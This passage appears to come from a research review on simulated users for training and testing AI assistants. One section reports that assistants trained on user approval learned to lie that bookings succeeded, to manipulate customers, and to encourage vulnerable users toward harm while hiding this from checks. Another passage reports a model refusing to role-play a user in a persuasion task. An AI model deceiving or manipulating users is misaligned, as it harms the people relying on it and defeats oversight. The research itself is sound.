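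Qian and colleagues trained assistants with either GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. Assistants trained with GPT-4o learned faster and ended up better, but those trained with Qwen3-32B also did well when GPT-4o played the user in the test. The assistants sometimes did better with real people than with simulated ones, which the team attributes to the helpful guidance people gave. This advantage may be specific to these tasks, since someone watching an assistant guess at a riddle might well give a hint. Both simulators were assistant models prompted to play users, so the study doesn't test simulators trained on what people actually wrote.

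### Changing only the simulator

Joseph Suh and colleagues made that comparison in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same method, judges and scoring instructions, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three were role-play simulators: the simplest invented the whole conversation from a short goal, another started from a real opening message in WildChat, and the third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was a trained user model, fine-tuned on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM-8b.

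Each conversation had up to five user messages. Two judge models scored it from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average. Unlike the assistant, the judges had access to the user's goal.

The team then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real requests held out from WildChat. Each request comes with a checklist of about eleven requirements. Three models that had not served as judges in training graded the answers.

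| Simulated user in training | Wins over the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play, invented opening | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, real opening and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on logs, real opening | 68.4% | 61.5% |

"Untrained" here means without this round of training, since the starting model was already a working assistant. Real openings helped, and personas added little. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time. Its lead over the plain role-play version was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points on the checklists, and was not significant in maths or coding. This makes sense if the simulator teaches an assistant how to deal with people but does little to help it solve problems.

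In the human study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. In each of at least five rounds, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play training over no training | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over no training | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
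| Fine-tuned simulator over plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants noticed no improvement from training with the usual kind of simulator, though the assistant's rewards had risen considerably. They often found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more personal and more aware of context, but some thought its responses were too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They described the assistant trained with the role-play simulator as thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

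However, the two simulators in the human study differed in more than fine-tuning. Training with the fine-tuned simulator always began with a real person's opening message, while the plain role-play simulator invented its own. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of the time against one trained with the role-play simulator and real openings, so the opening cannot explain the whole difference on that benchmark. The human study did not test assistants trained with role-play simulators that were given real openings or personas, so their win rates with people are unknown.

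Using a larger persona-prompted simulator did not help much. Assistants trained with one won 61.3% of comparisons with the untrained assistant when the simulator was the original 14B Qwen2.5, 60.0% when it was a newer 14B model, and 63.3% when it was a newer 32B model. These differences are within the margin of error. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so almost all of the improvement came from the step to the largest model. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures more of the variety in real messages when it is fine-tuned on them, whereas a larger persona-prompted model only writes more fluently.

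#### Unfamiliar simulators

The team also gave each trained assistant to simulators it had not met, including a second user model fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. These are average rewards out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
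| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the same logs | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later logs | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain role-play user, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator, as many earlier studies did, would see no reason to prefer one over another. When tested with the fine-tuned users, the assistant trained on plain role-play is about ten points behind. In a related comparison with the role-play simulator that uses real openings, the gap widened as the conversation went on.

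That assistant still scored twelve points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned users, but human participants saw no improvement. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator put the assistants in roughly the right order but exaggerated their gains. Some of the exaggeration may be because the writing tasks differ from WildChat's mixture. The reward is another likely reason, since training had already optimised the assistants for this kind of judge score. On WildBench, which uses separate judges, the plain role-play version had a much smaller advantage.

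The study is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to people, but its scope is narrow. The assistants had only three billion weights, or 1.5 billion in a supplementary experiment. A far more capable assistant might gain less, as the rerun of CollabLLM with a stronger starting model suggests. The human tasks were all English writing tasks chosen from a list. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so an assistant often responded to a history partly written by the other assistant. Nobody completed a whole task with one assistant alone, so the study measures only which replies people prefer.

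### MIMESIS: training a more difficult user

Fine-tuning on logs teaches a simulator what users typically write, which may include few of the awkward moments an assistant needs to practise handling. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a simulator to produce such moments, then used it to train an assistant. The simulator, also called MIMESIS, comes in two sizes, with four and nine billion weights.

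The model first learned to predict the human messages in 21.2 million examples from ODYSSIM's collection. It then trained on *ThoughtTrace*, learning to write a private thought before each message. Finally, reinforcement learning on several tasks together improved it on 23 simulation tasks from the SOUL benchmark and a new task about difficult behaviour.

The middle stage, training on *ThoughtTrace*, repaired damage from the stage before it, which trained on messages alone. On a test of reproducing people's mistakes, the original 9B model scored 60.7 and wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering. After training on messages alone, it scored 25.7 and wrote 56 words, because logged messages contain no reasoning and the model had learned to answer without any. Reinforcement learning without the *ThoughtTrace* stage raised the score only to 36.0, with a median of one word of reasoning.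 With that stage, the score was 63.0 and the median was 583 words.

For the difficult behaviours, GPT-5.6 read the *ThoughtTrace* conversations with their private notes and marked 862 passages where the user was being uncooperative. It then merged its labels into 13 categories:

| Concern | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Judging by an unstated standard; adding requirements after progress; adding restrictions that rule out the proposed solution; putting too many requests in one message; leaving something out and then blaming the assistant |
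| How the conversation runs | Not answering a clarifying question; switching goals abruptly; dropping a request unresolved; contradicting an earlier statement; treating something false as established |
| Pressure on the assistant | Insisting on something impossible; showing impatience without explaining what is wrong; making belittling or entitled remarks |

Unstated standards were by far the most common, with 285 cases. Many of these users had probably just changed their minds or not thought of a preference until they saw an answer, although the category names make them sound obstructive.

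MIMESIS practised the behaviours in customer-service scenarios with written records and policies. A third of the scenarios asked for no special behaviour, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time. A judge scored whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a suitable point ($p$), how natural the conversation was ($n$) and whether it fitted the task ($c$). The reward was

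$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}.$$

The software halved the reward if the simulator described its behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it would reply as a frustrated customer. The 9B model did this in 41% of early attempts and almost never after 50 training steps. Fit with the task has little weight in the reward, so if each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation that broke the scenario completely could still earn 0.9.

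The finished 9B model scored 65.7 on SOUL, compared with 64.9 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the general-purpose models. On RealUserSim's test of behaviour over a whole conversation, it matched the real user in 94.0% of judgements, compared with 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. It is still recognisable as a model. When a judge was asked to tell its conversations from human ones, the judge's accuracy was 38.7 percentage points from chance, out of a maximum of 50.

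A simulated user can also be too difficult. In one retail task, the customer is a private person who shares information only when necessary. The real participant asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, then provided both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them at once. MIMESIS-9B refused repeatedly and eventually asked to be transferred to someone else.

#### A human baseline from a different assistant

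Phan and colleagues argue that MIMESIS is about as hard to serve as a real customer. They report that GPT-5.5, as the assistant, succeeds in 63.6% of *τ-bench* conversations with people. Its success rate rises to between 82.4% and 84.4% when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the customer, and falls to 47.6% and 48.7% with the two Qwen models that MIMESIS started from. With every simulator trained for the role, the assistant's success rate is within 10.3 points of its rate with people.

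The human success rate appears to come from conversations with an older assistant. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people talking to GPT-5.2 also succeeded 63.6% of the time. The two papers' reference scores for human behaviour also match, apart from rounding, and *MIMESIS* describes no new human trial. Phan and colleagues therefore very likely reused the earlier human results and compared them with simulated conversations with a newer assistant.

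So some of the roughly 20-point gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is better at the job than GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 on both sides, and their highest success rate with a simulated customer was 77.8%, about 14 points above the rate with human customers. Prompted simulators seem to make *τ-bench* easier, but we can't tell by how much from the newer comparison.

The same doubt applies to the evidence in MIMESIS's favour. Its calibration error, the average difference between simulated and human success rates across groups of tasks, was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 as the customer. If people would succeed more often with GPT-5.5 than they did with GPT-5.2, a simulator that brings the rate close to 63.6% is harder to serve than real people are. When Zhou and colleagues tried another assistant, they similarly warned that the resulting scores were not directly comparable with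 a human baseline collected with GPT-5.2.

### Coaching from private thoughts

Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and used it to train Qwen3-8B as an assistant in five of the UserRL gyms. In one version, the simulator's private thoughts also served as feedback. The assistant saw only the customer's messages, but afterwards a separate coaching model read the assistant's reply, the thought it provoked and the customer's next message, and wrote a short note on how to improve. If the kettle customer thought "I already said no to store credit", the note might advise offering the replacement.

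Training does not ask for a new reply. It looks at the one the assistant already wrote and calculates how much more likely each token $y_k$ would have been if the assistant had read the note $h$ first:

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi(y_k \mid H, h, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid H, y_{<k}), \qquad w_k = \sigma(\beta \Delta_k).$$

Here $H$ is the conversation so far, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply already written, and $\sigma$ is the function from the DPO loss, not the standard deviation. An extra term in the loss, $-w_k \log \pi(y_k \mid H, y_{<k})$, makes each token more likely in future without the note, especially tokens with a high weight. Phan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5, so a token's weight is 0.73 if the note raises its log-probability by 0.2, and 0.27 if the note lowers it by 0.2. Because the term slightly reinforces even tokens that the note makes less likely, the method relies on GRPO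 to discourage bad replies. Unlike GRPO, the term provides some signal even when every conversation in a group has the same score.

The team tested three assistants with nine simulators that were not used in their training. Five were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were trained simulators, including OSim-8B. The assistant trained with GPT-5.5 as the user had a mean score of 26.10, the one trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54, and the one trained with MIMESIS and the coaching scored 31.09. Scores rose at each step with all nine simulators, though the gain from coaching ranged from 0.21 to 2.57 points.

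All of these results come from simulators, and Phan and colleagues state that transfer to people remains untested. The nine simulators' training data also overlaps with that of MIMESIS. OSim-8B, for example, was trained on the same collection of conversations and the same SOUL tasks.

The overall mean also hides where the gains came from. The published figures fit an average weighted by the number of test cases, which makes travel planning almost half of the total. Averaging each gym over the nine simulators gives a more mixed result:

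| Gym (test cases) | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | With coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (471) | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| *τ-bench* customer service (165) | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Finding the number rule (78) | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Finding out the user's intention (40) | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| All eight gyms (1,010) | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

About two thirds of the gain from switching to MIMESIS comes from the number puzzle and the intention task, which together have 118 test cases. The intention task counts for more than its number of test cases suggests because its scores run well above 100. Its gain is plausible evidence that MIMESIS is a more realistic user, since the task requires the assistant to ask the right questions and this gym was not part of training. But in the number puzzle, the user mostly applies a rule to whatever number the assistant suggests,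 and it is hard to see why human-like manners would help. Scores barely changed in customer service, the setting in which MIMESIS was trained to be difficult. The net gain from coaching comes from travel planning, and the changes in the other gyms roughly cancel out.

In the persuasion gym, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user on all 672 turns. The software replaced each refusal with a stock reply and a reward of zero, so every assistant scored zero with that simulator, which could be mistaken for a failure by the assistant. The zeros do not favour any assistant, but they lower every average that includes that simulator.

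### When the assistant exploits its user

An assistant can raise its score by serving the simulated user better or by exploiting something the simulator wrongly rewards. The flight-booking strategies of the 2000s learned to exploit such an error by repeating details to a simulated caller who answered anyway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a language model can learn much worse behavior in the same way.

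The experiment started with an 8B Llama assistant that had already had safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and several rounds of training made approved replies more likely, using a method designed for separate good and bad examples rather than GRPO. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to disapprove when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

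In another setting, users described a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, to an assistant acting as a therapist. When their approval depended on the assistant agreeing with them, it learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the users respond this way. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, while those of the other users implied that they were independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone spot-checking average conversations would probably have missed this.

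The usual remedies were unreliable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's results on safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was. Removing bad conversations from the training data with a model judge worked somewhat better, but in some settings the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed.

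Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that one setting, in which users enjoy the results of bad decisions, is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what an assistant will learn if such users exist, but not how many real people respond this way. The booking case requires the weakest assumption about users, because real customers can't see tool errors either.

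More recent evidence points to a milder problem. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with plain role-play seems to have overfitted to its simulator, but nobody found it deceiving anyone. *MIMESIS* cites the risk of manipulation but does not measure it, and one of its five training gyms rewards the assistant for changing the user's opinion. A higher score there could reflect better arguments or more effective pressure. The training recipes for UserRL and MIMESIS also omit a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. Qian and colleagues dropped it to encourage exploration, which is also how an assistant finds a simulator's mistakes.

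A frozen simulator becomes less reliable as training goes on, because the assistant's behavior changes and leads to conversations unlike those the simulator learned from. Besides short branches from real conversations, Suh and colleagues suggest having the simulator indicate when it is uncertain and retraining it on new conversations between people and the improved assistant. These measures should help against unrealistic responses, such as those of a simulated customer who accepts anything.

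More realistic simulated users would not have prevented the false booking confirmations. Even a perfectly realistic customer would be pleased to hear that the ticket was booked, and would learn the truth only at the airport. Training with more realistic users could also make the assistant better at deceiving people. Preventing this deception requires a reward that does not depend on the customer's impression, such as a check that the booking exists. Harmful encouragement of a vulnerable person is harder to catch, because no database records whether the advice was good.

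## How closely simulated users behave like real ones

Researchers measure the realism of simulated users in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. MIMESIS, for example, closely matched real users' behaviour on one test but was still recognisable as a model.

Measures also differ in whether they test level fidelity or effect fidelity. A simulator has level fidelity if it shows a behaviour as often as people do, and effect fidelity if its behaviour changes as people's does when the assistant acts differently. Suppose 30% of real customers with a cracked kettle object when an assistant offers store credit, but only 10% object when another assistant apologises first. If 30% of simulated customers object to both assistants, the simulator has the right level for the first but does not show that the second is better. If 50% object to the first and 30% to the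 second, the levels are wrong but the 20-point drop is right, so the simulator ranks the two assistants correctly.

| Measurement | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness of single messages | The simulator's next message and the one the person wrote at that point | Variety among users; drift once the simulator continues from its own messages |
| Telling human from machine | A judge's or detector's guesses about real and simulated conversations | How common each behaviour is; whether the differences matter to an assistant |
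| Comparison of populations | How often each behaviour occurs among many real and many simulated users | Whether behaviour changes with the assistant |
| Reaction to an unfamiliar assistant | The change in people's behaviour and in the simulator's when the assistant changes | Reactions to any assistant that nobody tried |

### Matching messages and fooling judges

Comparing single messages can favour the less realistic simulator. Suppose 70% of customers accept an offer and 30% object, and nothing earlier in the conversation reveals what a given customer will do. A simulator that accepts 70% of the time, as people do, agrees with the real customer in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A simulator that accepts 95% of the time is less realistic but agrees in 68%. A judge that compares one generated message with one real message has this problem, but the loss used to train UserLM-8b does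 not, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal people's.

*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users over whole transcripts, using 795 real conversations from four public collections. For each conversation, a model described the user's goal and manner, and a simulator then played the user's part. The assistant could see the original conversation and followed its course, so the real and simulated users received similar replies. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also hides any drift the simulator would otherwise have caused.

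A judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated how similar the simulated user was to the real one and, in a separate test, picked the one who sounded more human. It put Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of four other simulators. On two datasets centred on clarifying questions, it picked these two over the real person more than half the time. Since the alternative was a real person, this shows that the judge's criteria for sounding human don't match the people in the data.

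An experiment with less detailed prompts shows that a simulated user can sound more human while resembling a particular person less. On one of those collections, the judge preferred Claude's simulated user to the real one 62.0% of the time when the simulator had the full description. When the simulator had only a topic of three to eight words, this rose to 83.8%, but similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no description, the judge never preferred the simulator.

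Scores also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, average similarity ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges. The two GPT judges ranked GPT-4o's simulated user above the real person, while Claude and Gemini did not. The choice of judge may therefore partly explain Claude's high place in the main ranking, although human annotators' scores correlated moderately (0.53 to 0.70) with those Claude gave as a judge.

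Hathidara and colleagues also measured vocabulary, which does not require a judge, and got a different ranking. Claude's vocabulary was more varied than people's on one of the clarifying-question collections, but every simulator's was less varied than people's on the other. GPT-4o and Gemini came closest to people overall.

A detector trained to spot simulated users is much harder to fool than a general-purpose judge. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an assistant. They compared these with conversations by three simulated users built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on the real conversations.

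A model prompted to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones was right 57% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples, it was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, which means much of the difference is in word choice.

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which simulators it was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained one on the prompted simulator alone, it classified about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A detector trained on the fine-tuned simulator correctly flagged about 96% of the prompted one's. The fine-tuned simulator therefore lacks the more obvious signs of a machine but has subtler ones. This also suggests caution about results like UserLM-8b's high score on an earlier detector, which may be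 partly due to the detector not having been trained on that kind of model.

### Counting what users do

Developers can't learn what to fix from detection alone, so researchers label particular behaviours and count them. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users work with an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. The people held 2,124 conversations, and the simulated users, which ran on GPT models, held 1,856.

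| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Tokens per message | 178 | 37 |
| Polite in tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Gave no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |

The percentages are shares of conversations, as labelled by GPT-4o. In a manual check of 100 conversations, people agreed with at least 97% of its labels for these behaviours. Simulated and human users were more alike in how they organised the work. Most began with the whole plan and then went into detail (84% of simulated conversations and 94% of human ones), although simulated users did so in only 43% of gift-planning conversations.

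The comparison was not fully controlled. The simulated users talked only to GPT models, while people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The assistants' replies averaged 496 tokens to simulated users and 1,308 to people. To check whether the choice of model mattered, Wang and colleagues split the human conversations by model. People gave no feedback in 76.5% of conversations with GPT models and 68.6% of those with other models. This eight-point difference cannot explain the 71-point gap between simulated users and people, so the finding on feedback is fairly safe. Their finding that people noticed more false statements by the assistant is weaker, because participants judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones.

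*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using about 1,000 logged conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversations cover 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to songwriting, and each has at least four user messages about a single task. Seven simulated users attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The paper compares the simulated and real users on eight things: what they asked for, their feedback, their emotions, what they revealed about themselves, what they seemed to know, and the length, wording and errors of their messages.

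The prompted simulators were again easier to serve than real users. They praised the assistant more and revealed more about themselves. They also wrote more, averaging between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. Personas made some of these problems worse. When GPT-5.2 had a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic asking about diabetes, its average rose from 659 words to 2,102. Its gap from real users in self-disclosure rose from 58.0 to 91.5, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, and the other two models showed the same pattern. A relevant persona supplies personal details, which the models seem to mention far more readily than people do.

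UserLM-8b was closest to people on most of the measures. Its gap in feedback was 6.7, compared with 25.4 to 45.4 for the prompted simulators, and its gap in self-disclosure was 22.7. However, it wrote only 90 words per conversation, partly because Liu and colleagues followed the recommended settings and rejected any message from it shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. It also missed differences between topics. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM-8b did not.

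### Comparing whole populations

Counting behaviours one at a time can miss how they combine. Suppose half of all users are terse and half give feedback, but terse users never give feedback. A simulator could match both shares and still produce terse users who give feedback. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore described each user as a whole and sorted the descriptions into groups.

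The study used 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each of 24 simulators received the user goals from these conversations and talked to a large Qwen model, which acted as the assistant. The same Qwen model then described every real and simulated user in six ways: how they made requests, how they responded to the assistant, what background they gave, their style, and the function of each message under two standard labelling schemes. The prompts asked for descriptions without topic words, so a user debugging Python and one debugging a web page could get the same description.

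The team turned the descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 500 groups of similar users. The share of real users in each cluster $c$ gives a distribution $P$, and the share of simulated users gives $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

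The forward divergence, on the left, weights each cluster by how common it is among real users. The backward divergence weights it by how common it is among simulated ones. With just two clusters, customers who accept an offer and customers who object, suppose the real shares are 70% and 30% and the simulated shares are 95% and 5%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.95} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.05} \approx -0.21 + 0.54 \approx 0.32,$$

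$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.7} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.3} \approx 0.29 - 0.09 = 0.20.$$

The forward value is higher because the simulator largely misses a common behaviour, with 30% of real customers objecting but only 5% of simulated ones. If the shares were reversed, the two values would swap, so a high backward value means that the simulator often does something people rarely do. Missing a common behaviour is the more serious error for a developer testing an assistant on complaints, because the test would contain too few complaints.

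If the simulator never produced a behaviour that people show, the forward KL value would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues prevent this by adding a small amount to every cluster, so their KL values are not on the same scale as those in the example. They also report the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which Balog and Bakken used for the Norwegian reading test. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and has a maximum of about 0.69, reached when the distributions don't overlap.

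To find out how much two groups of real people differ, the team matched each conversation with one by another WildChat user who had a similar goal. These are some of the JS results:

| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
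| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (furthest from people on both tasks) | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed with GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed with UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulator was almost nine times as far from real users in coding as a second group of real users was. All 24 simulators did worse in writing than in coding. Most still did when the comparison used the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, so the descriptions did not create the difference. Larger models were not reliably better. In coding, for example, the 8B Llama model was closer to real users than the 70B one.

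For most simulators, the forward and backward values are similar, so the simulators miss some human behaviours and add some of their own. In the coding clusters, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposals and correcting errors. But it rarely produced the terse, businesslike users who are common in the logs, and it added greetings, enthusiasm and thanks. This agrees with the counts by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

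Simulators often resembled each other more than they resembled people. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators. A developer who tests an assistant with several prompted models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from that many models.

UserLM-8b differed most from the others, which makes it a natural candidate for mixing, where one of two simulators is picked at random to play the user in each conversation. On a fixed set of clusters, a mixture's JS divergence can't be higher than the average of its two simulators' divergences, so the useful test is whether the mixture beats the better simulator. Of the eleven pairs that Mehri and colleagues tried, four beat their better simulator on both tasks, five on one task and two on neither. The best mixture for coding closed about a tenth of the distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the matched real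 users. Mixing takes little effort and sometimes helps, but it does not supply behaviours that both simulators lack.

#### How far to trust the clusters

In a check on the clusters, 15 graduate students each saw 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of simulators changed little with other embedding models, clustering methods or numbers of clusters.

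The size of the gap is less certain than the ranking. The real users had talked to old versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer assistant, and real people might also behave differently with a better assistant. The matched real users don't correct for this because they also talked to ChatGPT. A perfect simulator would therefore probably score somewhat above 0.028. The simulators also had only a summary of each user's goal, without the real person's background.

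One of the six kinds of description is unreliable by itself. On one of the two labelling schemes, matched real users differed from each other by 0.321 in coding, so simulators' high scores on that scheme mean less than they seem to. Style gives clearer results, with a difference of only 0.028 between real users, compared with 0.356 for UserLM-8b and 0.550 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A deliberately bad assistant

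Mehri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues test only level fidelity, because they compare how common each behaviour is without changing the assistant in a controlled way. The ConvApparel study also tests effect fidelity. Its software randomly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, brought up irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue using incomplete product information. Because the assignment was random, differences in participants' behaviour can reasonably be attributed to the assistant.

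After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. Satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration averaged 0.06 and 0.16 respectively. Participants also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In the counterfactual test, Meshi and colleagues gave the example-based and fine-tuned simulators only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. A simulator that had merely memorised how shopping conversations usually go would behave as if it were still talking to the good assistant.

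| Simulator | Reaction to the unfamiliar bad assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | Stayed polite and patient for the most part |
| Prompt with real examples | More frustration and clarification questions, fewer acceptances |
| Fine-tuned | More frustration and clarification questions, fewer acceptances |

The prompted simulator adapted poorly even though it had been instructed to leave if it became too annoyed. In *ConvApparel*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, Meshi and Goldman (2026) call the simulator's politeness and patience unnatural. The example-based simulator also adapted in the reverse test, moving towards human behaviour with the good assistant after seeing only conversations with the bad one. There were too few of those conversations for fine-tuning.

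This result is more favorable to data-driven simulators than the detector results are. All three were easy to identify as machines, but two of them reacted to a worse assistant roughly as people did. For a developer comparing two versions of an assistant, that reaction may matter more than whether the simulator's wording shows that it is a machine.

The test compared only two assistants, both selling clothes. The good assistant sometimes disappointed people too, so its conversations probably contained some examples of frustration to learn from. A subtler change, such as an assistant that is a little too talkative, would be a harder test. The participants also knew they were using an experimental prototype that might work badly, which could have made them more patient than paying customers.

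Frustration is also hard for an observer to measure. To compare people with simulators, Meshi and colleagues had a judge infer users' feelings from the text. The judge's ratings of real participants correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.17, for both satisfaction and frustration. Human observers' ratings correlated no better with the participants' (0.155 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration), but much better with the judge's (0.579 and 0.485). The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The test therefore shows that the simulators' frustration looks like people's to an observer, but much of what people felt was not apparent from their text.

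### Why the rankings disagree

HumanLM ranked second of 24 in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison and fifth in their writing comparison. But it is near the bottom of the User-Sim Index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which scores simulated *τ-bench* customers against human ones.

The kind of task is a likely reason. A WildChat user wants a program or a text and can ask for it in many ways. A *τ-bench* customer must stick to a fixed request and a few private facts while the assistant works through the company's rules. The version of HumanLM that Mehri and colleagues tested is a small model, apparently trained on people's opinions, judging by its name, "humanlm-opinion". That training may help it react to a draft as a person would without helping it remember which flight to change. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

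Rankings can also change within a single study. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first of the 24 overall but sixth on style alone, where UserLM-8b ranks first. UserLM-8b ranks seventh overall in coding, yet a simple classifier using the same descriptions was least accurate at separating it from real users, although it still succeeded 90.9% of the time. The two measures can produce different rankings because a classifier can succeed using just one consistent difference, while the JS divergence adds up differences across all the clusters.

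Another problem with UserLM-8b's results is that its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied all of Mehri and colleagues' conversations and some of Liu and colleagues'. Both teams warn about this overlap. UserLM-8b is imitating the population it was trained on, while the other models have to infer that population's behavior from a prompt. It may also have seen some of the test conversations during training.

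The overlap probably doesn't explain all of UserLM-8b's lead, since the model also predicted human messages far better than a prompted model on PRISM, which was not in its training data. But that test covered only single messages. Someone would have to repeat these comparisons with logs from another service to find out whether the lead in whole conversations is real.

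## What a simulated user does to benchmark scores

The gap between simulated and real users matters most to a developer when it changes an assistant's score. Researchers can test whether it does fairly cleanly with *τ-bench*, by replacing the simulated customer with a person and keeping the tasks, the assistant and the scoring the same. The benchmark has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

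### One task from start to finish

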